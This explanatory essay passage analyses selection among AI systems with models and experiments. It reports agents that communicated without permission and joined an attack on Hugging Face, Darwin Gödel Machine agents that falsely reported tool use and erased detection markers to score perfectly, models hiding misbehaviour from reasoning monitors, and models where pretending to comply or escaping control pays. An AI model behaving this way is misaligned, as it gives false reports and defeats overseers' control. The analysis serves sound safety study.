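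Hanson accepts that copies with the same training could coordinate slightly more easily. But in *Cooperate or Specialize* he predicts that societies of emulations would be wary of clans of copies that cooperated too closely, because modern firms and nations do better when family loyalty does not interfere. If he is right, other systems could limit a clan's power by refusing its terms.

Present-day AI fits parts of both accounts. A chatbot that starts every conversation from the same weights, with no memory of earlier ones, already works much like Shulman's short-lived copies, and this did not depend on its willingness to be deleted. Hanson's objection about lost experience is also weaker for neural networks, because developers can pool what many copies learn, which might not be possible with emulated brains. But agents that keep long-term memories and specialise in particular jobs are closer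 to Hanson's picture, and the more companies rely on such memories, the less they can assume that copies of one model will have the same goals.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents whose cybersecurity skills OpenAI was testing cooperated in an attack on Hugging Face, the case Boudry's reader had raised against him. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated without permission, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to join the attack. This account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and sent investigators to OpenAI. METR relied heavily on AI systems to analyse the records and describes those systems as often unreliable, so the account may be wrong in places.

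Some of the agents risked their own tasks in experiments meant to gain information for the group. This looks like the self-sacrifice in Shulman's superorganisms, and it let the agents achieve things that none could have achieved alone. It also weakens the hope that many separate agents would keep one another in check.

The incident shows coordination rather than evolution. The agents faced a common obstacle, and a way round it would have helped many of them, so Hamilton's rule is not needed to explain their cooperation. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. Their cooperation had not evolved over generations in which less cooperative agents left fewer successors, and an agent that risked its task for the others gave up no offspring. For selection to act on this behaviour, cooperative agents would have to leave more successors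 that inherited the tendency. A developer could cause this by accident if it trained later models on successful runs without noticing how the agents had succeeded.

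## What does the mathematics of selection predict?

Suppose two variants of an AI agent share a pool of computers. The fitter one makes up 10 per cent of the population and leaves 1.1 successors for every one that its rival leaves. It is easiest to follow the odds, meaning the number of fitter agents divided by the number of rivals. They start at 1 to 9, and each generation multiplies them by 1.1:

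odds after *t* generations = (1/9) × 1.1^*t*

A variant that starts as 10 per cent of the population with a 10 per cent fitness advantage reaches half the population when 1.1^*t* = 9, after about 23 generations, and 93 per cent after 50. Starting a thousand times rarer, as one agent in ten thousand, delays it surprisingly little. It then reaches half after about 97 generations, roughly four times as long. The size of the advantage matters more. With an advantage of only 1 per cent and the same 10 per cent start, the variant takes about 221 generations to reach half.

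Agents that also learn can adapt much faster. Lo and Zhao simulated a population that grew more slowly than it could have because conditions had changed and only one individual in ten thousand behaved in the way best suited to the new conditions. Selection alone took 145 generations on average to remove 99 per cent of this shortfall in growth. Removing it took 22 generations when individuals also learned and passed on what they learned, and about 4 when they also tried ten variants of themselves per generation and kept the best.

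### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

In the early 1970s George Price found an equation for how the average of any trait changes in a population with any number of variants. Suppose type *i* makes up a share *x*ᵢ of the population and has fitness *f*ᵢ and trait value *z*ᵢ, such as its score on a test of honesty. The population's average fitness is *F*, and its average trait value is *Z*.

Reproduction changes the share of type *i* from *x*ᵢ to *x*ᵢ*f*ᵢ/*F*, so types with above-average fitness become more common. Successors may also differ from their parents. If the successors of type *i* differ from it by *d*ᵢ on average, the new average of the trait is

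*Z*(new) = Σ (*x*ᵢ*f*ᵢ/*F*) × (*z*ᵢ + *d*ᵢ)

where Σ means adding up over all types. Subtracting the old average, *Z*, gives the Price equation:

*Z*(new) − *Z* = Cov(*f*, *z*)/*F* + Σ (*x*ᵢ*f*ᵢ/*F*) × *d*ᵢ

Cov(*f*, *z*), the covariance of fitness and the trait, measures selection. It equals the average of *f* × *z* minus the product of the averages of *f* and *z*, and it is positive if fitter types tend to have more of the trait. The sum on the right measures how much the trait changes between parents and successors, giving most weight to the parents that reproduce most.

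The equation holds for any population because it is only bookkeeping. For the same reason, it cannot show by itself whether AI will become more or less honest. That requires evidence about whether honest systems get more computing power than dishonest ones, and whether their successors stay honest.

The British statistician Ronald Fisher had published a famous special case in 1930. Let the trait be fitness itself, and suppose successors are exactly like their parents, so that every *d*ᵢ is zero. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, a measure of how much it differs across the population, so

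*F*(new) − *F* = Var(*f*)/*F*

Variance cannot be negative, so average fitness never falls. In the opening example, average fitness starts at 1.01 and the variance is 0.0009, so average fitness rises by about 0.00089 in the first generation. It keeps rising until only the fitter variant is left.

This form of the theorem also requires each type's fitness to stay the same whatever the others do. An agent that gains computing power by sabotaging its neighbours violates that condition and could spread while average fitness falls.

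### Why fitness can fall

When copying is imperfect, the change in average fitness is the sum of two terms in the Price equation, one for selection and one for copying errors. If copying errors made successors 0.001 less fit than their parents on average, this loss would outweigh the gain of 0.00089 from selection, and average fitness would fall slightly. Most random changes to a working design make it worse, so in biology mutation usually lowers average fitness while selection raises it.

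Large changes can alter which type wins. Suppose type A leaves ten successors, of which three work, while type B leaves five, of which four work. If the working successors are like their parents, B multiplies by four each generation and A by three, even though A produces twice as many successors. Biologists call this survival of the flattest. They picture A on a tall, narrow peak of fitness, where a small change in any direction greatly reduces fitness, and B on a low plateau, where it makes little difference.

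*Selection for Fitness vs. Selection for Robustness in RNA Secondary Structure Folding* describes the same reversal in a model of RNA, a molecule that carries the genes of many viruses. At low mutation rates the faster-copying molecules win. At higher rates slower ones can displace them, provided that enough of their mutants still copy well. Experiments with viruses have confirmed the prediction, according to Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. He gives a formula for the long-run growth of a population on a bell-shaped peak:

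growth = *f*(max) × [2 / (2 + *v* + √(*v*² + 4*v*))]^(*d*/2)

Here *f*(max) is the height of the peak, *d* is the number of independent ways in which designs can vary, and *v* is the square of the ratio of the typical mutation size to the peak's width. If *d* = 2, a population on a peak of height 2 that is only as wide as a typical mutation shrinks, multiplying by 0.76 per generation, while a population on a peak of height 1.2 that is ten times as wide grows, multiplying by 1.09.

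An AI that redesigns its successors can make much larger changes from one generation to the next than a virus can. A brilliant system whose redesigns usually fail could therefore lose to a mediocre one whose redesigns usually work.

### Harris's tree of programs

Kenneth Harris, of University College London, thinks biological models fit self-designing AI badly because they assume small, random and roughly reversible changes. An AI might design a successor that has little in common with it. The number of possible programs that fit in a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits. Almost all of them would crash or do nothing, but Harris expects that many could design successors. He also expects that a line of such programs would practically never return to an earlier program.

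He therefore models AI evolution as an infinite tree branching from one starting program. Each program has fixed probabilities of proposing particular successors. People control fitness but not these probabilities, which depend on how the program works. Fitness in the model is the amount of computing power people give to a program's descendants. They might base it on how well the program does a set task or on their own judgement of the program.

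Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, which is the geometric mean of the average fitness of a program's descendants in each generation, taken over more and more generations. A geometric mean is suitable because growth compounds. For example, if one lineage has an average fitness of 2 in every generation and another alternates between 3 and 1, both have an ordinary average of 2, but the alternating lineage has a geometric mean of only √3, or about 1.73. If they start out equal, the steady lineage makes up about 95 per cent of the population after 20 generations.

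Harris proves that a descendant's lineage exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's exponent reflects the best prospects among all its descendants. A particular descendant may lack those prospects. If every exponent exists, a branch whose exponent is lower than the starting program's eventually shrinks to a negligible share, however well it does at first. In some trees the geometric mean doesn't converge, so Harris uses upper and lower limits instead.

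*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows how far the interests of a copy and its lineage can diverge. In its example, the environment rewards finishing a task in 80 per cent of generations and following a rule of conduct in the other 20 per cent. All copies face the same conditions, and only those that took the rewarded action leave successors. A copy does best by always choosing the task, which succeeds 80 per cent of the time, but if every copy does so, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule. The lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80 per cent of its copies choose the task and 20 per cent follow the rule, although each copy then succeeds only 68 per cent of the time.

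Extinction is less final for AI than for animals, since a company that has kept the weights can restart a lineage. But a system's own success can differ from its descendants', and this is already a practical problem. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a program that searches for better coding agents. Its developers found that an agent's test score did not match its potential for self-improvement, so they rate each agent by how well its descendants perform.

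### When does fitness reach its maximum?

Harris's tree alone does not guarantee progress. In his simplest counterexample, each program designs exactly one successor, and each successor is less fit than the last. Fitness falls towards zero, and selection can't prevent this because there is never an alternative to select. Harris notes that even an intelligent program might design worse successors, because a temporary decline might be a necessary step towards later success.

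A modest safeguard would be for every program to have at least some fixed probability, η (eta), of producing a successor as fit as itself. Harris calls this condition η-preservation. If there is a highest fitness, *f**, that the tree can reach or approach, the geometric mean of average fitness over time will eventually be at least about η × *f**. With η = 0.1 and *f** = 20, this lower bound is about 2. Average fitness can still rise and fall forever.

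A stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only more locked copies. If this condition holds and fitness has an upper limit, average fitness converges to *f**, and almost the whole population ends up with fitness arbitrarily close to it.

To see why, we can pick a level just below the maximum, such as 9.95 when the maximum is 10. The tree contains a fitter program, whose locked copies multiply by more than 9.95 per generation. The rest of the population multiplies by at most 9.95, because unlocked programs above that level keep losing a share of their offspring to the fit, locked lines. The level must be close enough to the maximum for this loss to keep their growth within that limit. The fit, locked lines therefore take over, and the same argument works for levels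 still closer to 10.

The theorem does not limit how long this takes. If a line with fitness 10 starts as a millionth of the population and the rest of the population has fitness 9.9, the line needs about 1,375 generations to reach half, or nearly 700 years if each generation takes six months. The maximum is also only the highest fitness that descendants of the starting program can reach or approach, and a different starting program might have led to a higher one.

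The condition that guarantees progress also means that almost all the systems running in the end are locked copies, which no longer redesign themselves, while a shrinking minority keeps searching for better designs. In reality, a locked copy might not keep its fitness, since customers' needs change and rivals find its weaknesses.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-modifying coding agent that Müller and colleagues cited, has a weaker safeguard of this kind. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) keep an archive of earlier agents that can still edit code, and each has some chance of becoming a parent again. This produced better agents than always building on the latest version. The archive preserves good designs even when most of the population lacks them.

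If fitness has no upper limit, locking is not enough. A new program can be so much fitter than everything before it that its offspring outnumber all the older locked lines, and most of those offspring may be useless. This can happen repeatedly, with low-fitness programs making up a large share of the population each time, even as average fitness reaches new highs. Computing power is finite, so real fitness must have some limit, but a limit far above present levels might still allow a long series of these upheavals.

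### Can human welfare collapse while fitness rises?

In Harris's model, fitness is whatever people reward with computing power, which may not be what is good for them. He calls a program's value to people its utility, and treats the population's utility as the average over its programs. Two equally fit programs may differ in utility, so he uses the expected utility at each level of fitness.

If locking holds, fitness has an upper limit, and expected utility is bounded and changes smoothly with fitness, then average utility converges to the expected utility of programs with the maximum fitness. This result is good for people only if the fittest programs are good for them. If the fittest programs are chatbots that keep lonely people talking all night, the population converges to such chatbots.

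The result fails if utility has no lower limit. Harris gives the example of a utility equal to the logarithm of fitness, which is minus infinity when fitness is zero. A single program with zero fitness then makes average utility minus infinity, even if every other program has the maximum fitness. Such a program leaves no descendants, but that does not undo the damage it did while running.

Infinite harm is a mathematical convenience, but a large finite harm can have much the same effect. If an ordinary program is worth 1 unit and one program in a billion does a trillion units of damage, the average is −999. With finite harm, average utility recovers once such programs become rare enough. But this average covers only the programs now running, so it can recover even if a harmful program has already caused an irreversible catastrophe.

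### Why capability and deception can rise together

Harris's result about deception is the most relevant to the dispute over domestication, because in his model people decide how much computing power every lineage receives. Suppose their judgement rewards both real capability and skill at deceiving them, so that

fitness = contribution from capability + contribution from deception

System A is honest and slightly more capable than system B, which can mislead its evaluators. A third design, C, combines the strengths of both.

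| System | Capability | Deception | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 12 |

Suppose the population contains only A and B, and B starts with 10 per cent of it. B leaves 1.1 times as many successors as A, so it overtakes A after about 23 generations, as in the opening example. Average fitness rises from 10.1 towards 11, as Fisher's theorem predicts, while average capability falls from 9.9 towards 9. The Price equation also predicts this fall, because the less capable system is fitter, which makes the covariance between fitness and capability negative.

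That decline happens only because people have to choose between A's capability and B's deception. Suppose a successor of B regains the lost point of capability and keeps the deception, which makes it a C. C leaves 12 successors for every 11 that B leaves. Even if C starts as one system in a thousand, it passes half the population after about 80 generations. Average capability climbs back towards 10, while deception stays at 2. Anyone who tracked only capability would see it dip and then fully recover.

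Harris proves the general version under locking and bounded fitness. If capability and deception contribute separately to fitness, and designers can change each without affecting the other, both contributions converge to their highest reachable values. Total fitness is highest when the most capable design is combined with the deception that adds most to fitness, so a fitter rival is possible whenever either contribution falls short.

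The proof assumes that deception increases fitness, so it can't establish this. It makes part of Hendrycks's verbal argument precise. But if retraining made every kind of deception reduce fitness, the same proof would support Boudry's view and predict honesty.

The outcome also depends on whether capability and deception are independent. If deception takes computing power away from useful work, there may be no design that matches C. Selection would then favor the compromise with the highest total, which could be B, and people would end up with systems that are both less capable and less honest. But general intelligence might improve both traits, in which case selecting for capability would increase deception even if deception itself gave no advantage.

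### Adding people's responses

Harris says his model is extremely simplified. Its AI systems do not communicate, form alliances or compete strategically. They do not adjust their designs to the state of the population or to what people do, and people do not respond to the systems. The tree also rules out merging two programs or reusing parts of old ones.

Some of these omissions probably make the model too slow. A developer who could merge A and B might get C in one step, without waiting for a successor of B to regain the lost capability. Agents can also communicate, as OpenAI's did in July, so a trick for misleading evaluators could spread through a group without any agent leaving more successors. Leaving out human learning has the opposite effect. In the model, people reward B's deception for ever, whereas real evaluators might discover it and change the rules. An AI could adapt to the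 new rules too, so it is hard to know whether the missing responses would favour AIs or people.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) adds some of these responses. In its model, copies of an AI can use part of their resources to help people or use everything to multiply. Occasionally a failure hits all the copies in a lineage, and people help to restore them. Selection favours helpfulness only if people reward or restore helpful copies more often than others. Making humanity richer is not enough, since rival lineages benefit from that without using their own resources to help.

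Suppose failures occur in 2 per cent of AI generations, helping uses 10 per cent of a copy's resources, and people offer no reward except restoration. Even if people never misjudge a copy and the AI can't restore itself, selection favours helping only 20 per cent of the time (0.02 divided by 0.10). It favours no help if people judge correctly less than about 86 per cent of the time, or if the AI becomes about a fifth as good at restoring itself as people are. But if people give direct rewards in normal times and judge correctly 90 per cent of the time, a reward worth 12.5 per cent of a copy's normal output is enough for selection to favour constant helpfulness.

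Punishment is less straightforward. In another example from the model, complying reduces an AI's growth by 10 per cent, pretending to comply by 15 per cent, and escaping human control by 20 per cent. Evaluators make mistakes 10 per cent of the time, so they sometimes punish compliant systems, but they never catch a pretender. The table shows each strategy's growth as a share of what it would be without these reductions or any penalties.

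| Penalty (share of growth lost) | Openly disobeys | Complies | Pretends to comply | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

Compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. A weaker penalty does not outweigh what systems lose by obeying, while a stronger one hurts wrongly accused systems so much that pretending becomes the safer strategy. The range would widen if evaluators were more accurate or if systems lost more by pretending.

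Lo and Zhao caution that the quantities in their model are hard to estimate, so these thresholds are not forecasts. The AI systems in the model also follow inherited rules and do not anticipate what people will do. But the model shows that human responses can reverse the direction of selection, a possibility that Harris's fixed fitness function excludes.

### Can objective tests be gamed?

Harris suggests taking human judgement out of the decision about which systems reproduce. If computing power went to the programs that did best on a well-defined task with automatic scoring, charming an evaluator would not help. In the example, the contribution from deception would drop to zero, A and C would both have a fitness of 10, and both would outgrow B. But A would have no advantage over C, so an objective test of capability would stop rewarding deception but would not select against deception that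 already exists.

Harris accepts that such tests would still allow reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what the test is meant to measure. He argues only that they would not specifically encourage systems to deceive human evaluators. Lo and Zhao show mathematically that, if a test favours the wrong behaviour, searching through more variants just gets an agent to that behaviour sooner. Suppose an agent ought to ask for permission in 60 per cent of cases, but the test gives its top score for asking in 70 per cent. An agent that starts at 40 per cent will improve until it reaches 60 and then get worse as it moves towards 70, while its score rises throughout.

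An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine falsely reported that it had used software tools. The evaluation relied on markers in the agent's logs to detect these false reports, and a descendant earned a perfect score by removing the markers without fixing the problem. Although the scoring was automatic, the change also destroyed evidence that a human investigator would have wanted.

Brennan and colleagues cite further evidence that gaming a test is closely related to deceiving people. In a 2025 experiment, models that had learned to exploit coding tests later behaved badly in unrelated safety tests. In another, researchers penalised misbehaviour that was visible in a model's written reasoning, and under strong pressure the model hid it instead of stopping. These experiments involved training, not competition between lineages, but they show that an automatic reward can produce concealment.

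An objective test can also leave out what people care about. Brennan and colleagues show that an environment that rewards only finished tasks favours agents that always put the task before rules of conduct. Adding conduct to the test would help to the extent that a program can score it reliably.

People also write the tests and fix them when they find a loophole. Like the screening for deception in the earlier example, these fixes would remove exploits that leave obvious traces but miss hidden ones. Selection would therefore favour systems that hide their exploits from the people who maintain the tests, even though no person scores the systems.

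## What have experiments with evolving programs and AI agents shown?

Biologists and computer scientists have run evolution experiments on computers for decades, so there is experimental evidence as well as mathematics. The longest experiments used programs of a few dozen instructions, and researchers mostly did not intervene. Experiments with language models are newer and shorter, and in most of them people decided what counted as success.

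### Parasites in Tierra

Around 1990 Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, built a simulated computer called Tierra, with memory for 60,000 instructions. Ray put in a single program of 80 instructions, which measured its own length, reserved a free block of memory that size, copied itself there and set the copy running. The system made occasional random errors. When the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper removed the oldest programs first, and sooner if they had malfunctioned. Some programs left more copies than others before the reaper removed them, and this was the only source of selection, since nobody scored the programs.

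Shorter programs soon appeared, since they had less to copy. Programs of 45 instructions with no copying routine followed. Tierra let any program run its neighbours' instructions but not overwrite them, and these short programs were parasites that reproduced by running a neighbour's copying routine. They arose when a single changed instruction turned a marker in the middle of Ray's program into the marker for its end. The program then measured itself as 45 instructions long and left the copying routine out of its offspring.

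Hosts then evolved resistance, and some became parasites on the parasites. When a parasite ran their code, they took over its processing time and used it to copy themselves. This wiped out the parasites and left a population of close relatives. In that population, programs evolved that could reproduce only by passing control back and forth with neighbours like themselves. Then cheats appeared, 27 instructions long, that sat between the cooperators and seized control as it passed. Evolution also produced a self-sufficient program of 22 instructions, far shorter than the one Ray had written.

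Nothing in Tierra had intentions or any representation of a rival, so the parasites are a clear case of selfishness in the evolutionary sense. But they depended on Ray's decision to let programs run each other's code.

### Complexity and conflict in Avida

Avida, a system that Chris Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown developed in the 1990s, gives each program its own protected memory. It also gives extra processing time to programs that perform logical operations on numbers, so people have some influence over what evolves.

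In 2003 Richard Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how complicated abilities evolve. The hardest operation they rewarded tests whether two numbers match, digit by digit. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations also earned rewards, and in none of 50 when they didn't. Some of the mutations that led to it were harmful when they first occurred. This supports the point about smooth and rugged fitness landscapes, because selection reached a difficult design only when intermediate designs were also useful.

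In 2014, Luis Zaman and colleagues added parasites to a population of evolving programs. A parasite could infect a host only if both performed at least one of the same logical operations, and it then took processing time from the host. Hosts could escape by switching to operations that the parasites did not perform, until the parasites evolved those too. Hosts that evolved alongside parasites ended up performing more complex operations than hosts that evolved with only the experimenters' rewards. If something similar happened among AI systems, they could develop abilities that no customer had asked for.

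### Programs that defeated their tests

Ofria tried to stop Avida programs from evolving to reproduce faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system tested the mutant in isolation and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then the copying rate began to rise again. The test always used the same input numbers, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those numbers. Ofria changed the test to use random inputs like those in the main environment. The programs then evolved to perform the operations that sped up their copying only some of the time, using the random inputs to determine when, so a program that performed them half the time would look slow in about half its tests.

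This story comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), in which Joel Lehman and dozens of colleagues collected incidents from their own research. In another incident, a system that evolved repairs for faulty software compared each program's output with a file of correct answers. One program deleted the file and produced no output, so the comparison found no difference. In a tournament of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board, an evolved player won by choosing squares so far away that its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent the board.

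Researchers contributed the cases that had surprised them, so the collection can't show how often such things happen. It does show that a program can behave differently under test without having any concept of a test. Ofria's programs survived only if they reacted to a particular set of numbers.

### Replicators without a designer

Ray wrote the first Tierran program by hand, so his experiment left open whether self-copying has to start with a designer. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, mostly at Google, examined this question in *Computational Life* (2024). They filled a simulated soup with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. The system repeatedly joined two strings, ran the result as a program that could rewrite any part of itself, and cut it back into two. It did not score the programs or reward copying.

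At first most strings did very little, but in about 40 per cent of runs, self-copying programs appeared within 16,000 rounds and took over the soup. This also happened when the researchers turned off random mutation, so the main cause was the way the strings rewrote each other. In another, very simple programming language, a self-copying program that the researchers wrote by hand could spread, but none arose spontaneously.

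The experiment weakens the assumption that self-replication must begin with a person who intends it. It is poor evidence that a modern AI system will copy itself by accident, because a copying routine in that soup takes up a few bytes, while a large model's weights take up hundreds of billions.

### Language models as a source of mutations

Iizuka (2026) points out in *The Stacked Autoencoder Evolution Hypothesis* that mutations in Tierra and Avida alter single instructions, and that adaptation comes from slowly accumulating small changes. A language model can rewrite a whole function at once, guided partly by what the function is for. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses such a model in an evolutionary loop (Google DeepMind, 2025).

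AlphaEvolve starts with a few simple programs. A language model writes altered versions of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, runs and scores each new program. The highest-scoring programs become the parents of the next round. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several.

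The evolving programs were usually methods of searching for a solution, not solutions themselves. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best result so far. Programs that searched widely tended to do well early on, and those that made fine adjustments did well later. The programs' success changed what it took to succeed, as it did for the hosts and parasites in Avida, though here the programs competed for a score that people had defined.

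Georgiev and colleagues also compared language models as sources of variation. On one problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many attempts as an expensive one but cost less overall. Runs that used only the best models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in a cheaper one, perhaps because the cheaper model's ideas, though weaker, were different. Hints from people also helped a great deal. On another problem, the system found much better constructions after the researchers told it how good a construction could be, but not how to build one.

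AlphaEvolve also exploited faulty tests. If an evaluator checked a condition such as positivity only at certain points, the system could find a function that met the condition at those points but violated it between them. Georgiev and colleagues call this a "cheating phenomenon". Lehman's contributors had seen the same behavior in systems with a less capable source of mutations.

According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve has made training its own underlying language models more efficient. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system's algorithms were running in critical parts of the company's infrastructure. Selection among programs can therefore improve the language models that supply the mutations, though engineers still decide which discoveries to use.

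### An agent that rewrites its own code

The "Gödel" in Darwin Gödel Machine comes from an older theoretical proposal for a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with tests. The evolving agents are coding assistants. Each combines a language model, whose weights never change, with code that contains the agent's tools, instructions and working methods. Offspring inherit this code.

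In each iteration, the system picks a parent from its archive of working agents, favouring those that score well and have few children. The parent receives records of its test attempts, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to implement it.

Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 iterations on each of two sets of programming problems. On SWE-bench, a set of real faults in published software, the best agent's success rate rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other things, the agents evolved a tool for editing single passages instead of whole files and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best. Because each iteration added only one agent, no lineage could be nearly as long as those in Tierra.

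When one unchanging agent made all the modifications, progress soon tapered off, which suggests that the evolving agents had become better at improving agents. The line of descent that led to the best agent on SWE-bench twice passed through an agent that scored worse than its parent. A system that kept only the current best agent would have discarded both and never produced their descendants.

The improvements also worked with other language models. Zhang and colleagues ran the best agent's code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not been used in the search, and it solved 59.5 per cent of the SWE-bench problems, against 19 per cent with the original code. This supports the expectation that useful code will pass easily between otherwise unrelated AI systems.

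Some of the measured improvement came from picking the highest of many noisy scores, which favours luck as well as ability. During the Polyglot search, the best agent scored 38 per cent on a 50-problem sample but only 30.7 per cent on the full set.

The agent mentioned earlier, which removed the markers used to detect false reports, came from a separate run of 150 iterations. It reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications, although its instructions told it to leave the markers alone. The best agent that dealt with the problem honestly scored 1.67. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code, and they found that agents gamed the measure more often when they could see it. Cheating was the quicker way to a higher score, and nothing in the system favored honesty.

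### Breeding, or a step towards open evolution?

Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem, and stress that its agents improve their own coding ability as well as their scores. Boudry quotes them on this last point but classes the system as breeding, because people chose the tests. With help from the chatbot Claude, Boudry compares the system to a corn breeder, and Tierra to a dish of bacteria exposed to antibiotics.

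The disagreement is easier to settle if one separates the parts of the process.

| | Tierra | AlphaEvolve | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes the new version | The program itself | Outside software | The parent agent, when outside software selects it |
| Where variation comes from | Random errors | A language model's rewriting | The agent's rewriting of its own code |
| What determines the number of offspring | Speed of copying and survival | Score on the user's test | Benchmark score and number of existing children |
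| Whether the evolving programs can alter that rule | Partly, because they are one another's environment | No | No |

Müller and colleagues are right about the first two rows. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the evolving agents produce the new variants themselves, which the programs evolved by AlphaEvolve do not do. Boudry is right about the last two rows, which determine whether humans control selection. Outside software selects which agents reproduce, so an agent that found a way to multiply without solving programming problems would gain nothing.

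Zhang and colleagues suggest that future agents could also rewrite the procedure that keeps the archive and chooses the parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, the recent Hyperagents and the older Gödel Agent, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. Another system, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its own tools while working on a task, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). None of this frees agents from human-chosen goals. But the agent that removed the markers had already interfered with the measurement meant to select it, and an agent with access to the selection procedure could interfere with that too.

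### Strategies that spread between agents

AI agents can also pass on ways of treating others. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested this in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Twelve agents, all running on the same language model, played a game in which one agent could give some of its resources to another, who received twice the amount given. Donors had information about the recipient's past behavior. The six richest agents survived each generation, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

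Over ten generations, populations running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous and ended up far richer. Those on Gemini 1.5 Flash improved little, and those on GPT-4o did not learn to cooperate. Letting agents spend resources to punish one another helped the Claude populations further. Results also varied between runs with the same model, depending partly on how generous the first generation was.

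Reputation can sustain cooperation among AI agents even when selection rewards individual wealth. Whether it did so depended on the model's existing tendencies, which ten generations of selection did not override. These models are now old, and their ranking is weak evidence of how newer models would compare.

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025, revised February 2026) report more worrying results in *Alignment Tipping Process*. They argue that agents trained to follow rules can abandon them after release if breaking them is rewarded. The agents in their experiments do not reproduce. They keep the same weights and learn from a record of earlier rounds in their prompts, so their behaviour changes within a lifetime or through imitation of other agents.

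In the first test, an agent could answer mathematical problems directly, which used 0.2 units, or with a programming tool, which used 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth using on an easy problem only if it raised the chance of success by at least 42 percentage points, but on a hard problem 10 points were enough. After practice on easy problems, agents used the tool less on hard ones too. Over five rounds, a small model that Han and colleagues had trained to use the tool went from using it on 57 per cent of hard problems to 17 per cent, and its accuracy fell from 59 to 45 per cent. The accuracy of the same model without that training fell less, from 55 to 50 per cent.

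This is a failure, but an odd example of "self-interested" behaviour, because the agents did worse on the problems that offered the highest rewards. It looks more like a bad habit learned from unrepresentative experience.

The second test is closer to a population. Over three rounds, eight agents chose whether to collude. Colluders' capital grew by 20 per cent if enough agents colluded to reach a threshold and shrank by 20 per cent if they didn't, while the other agents' capital stayed the same. Every agent then saw what everyone had done. With a threshold of two or four, collusion spread, even among agents trained to avoid it. With a threshold of six or eight, it usually collapsed, often almost to nothing.

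The binomial distribution shows why the threshold matters so much. With a threshold of four, the more effective of two training methods cut the collusion rate from 76.8 to 35.7 per cent. Suppose that each of eight agents independently colludes with that lower probability, *p* = 0.357. The chance that at least *t* of them do so is

Σ C(8, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(8 − *k*), adding up from *k* = *t* to 8

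where C(8, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* agents out of eight. This comes to 84 per cent for a threshold of two, 31 per cent for four and 3 per cent for six. Agents with exactly the same inclinations would therefore usually see collusion succeed in one setting and fail in another, and then imitate what they had seen.

The word "collusion" may mislead here. In the one game that Han and colleagues reproduce in detail, the agents chose whether to share information or keep it, and nothing in their quoted reasoning suggests that they thought sharing was wrong. Five of the eight agents shared in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. This is good evidence that agents imitate each other, but weaker evidence that they will knowingly give up a moral rule.

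In a third test, unlike in the paper's general conclusion, training before release held up, at least for the six rounds tested. Groups of agents bargained over a number, with some assigned to push it up and others to push it down. Untrained agents increasingly moved the wrong way, but those trained to stick to their roles kept their error rate low throughout.

### Language models that reproduce

In AlphaEvolve, language models produce mutations but do not reproduce. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026), Arend Hintze of Dalarna University in Sweden made language models themselves reproduce. His study comes closer than the others to natural selection among AI systems, though the systems are tiny.

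Each organism has a genome, a short text that is also a computer program. When the program runs, it builds a small language model and trains it to output the genome's text. A sandbox then prompts the trained model with "Let there be life!", and the model's output becomes the genome of a child. Errors in the output are the mutations. The sandbox runs every genome under the same rules, and it gave the organisms no task in the main population experiment.

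The first organism had a genome of 1,791 characters and a model with about 1.2 million weights. Over three generations, 43 of its 60 offspring were exact copies, an error rate of about one character in 5,000. The other 17 were all sterile, because almost any error breaks a program. Hintze then added comments, which a computer ignores when it runs a program. Harmless errors in the comments passed from parent to child to grandchild, so the system had both heredity and variation.

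To see selection at work, he designed a bad copier, which made exact copies only 5.5 per cent of the time, and put it in a population of 100. Each organism had a budget of 40 units of computing, where a unit is a trillion arithmetic operations. Training its model used up part of the budget, and each child cost one unit of what was left:

number of offspring = 40 − cost of training, rounded down

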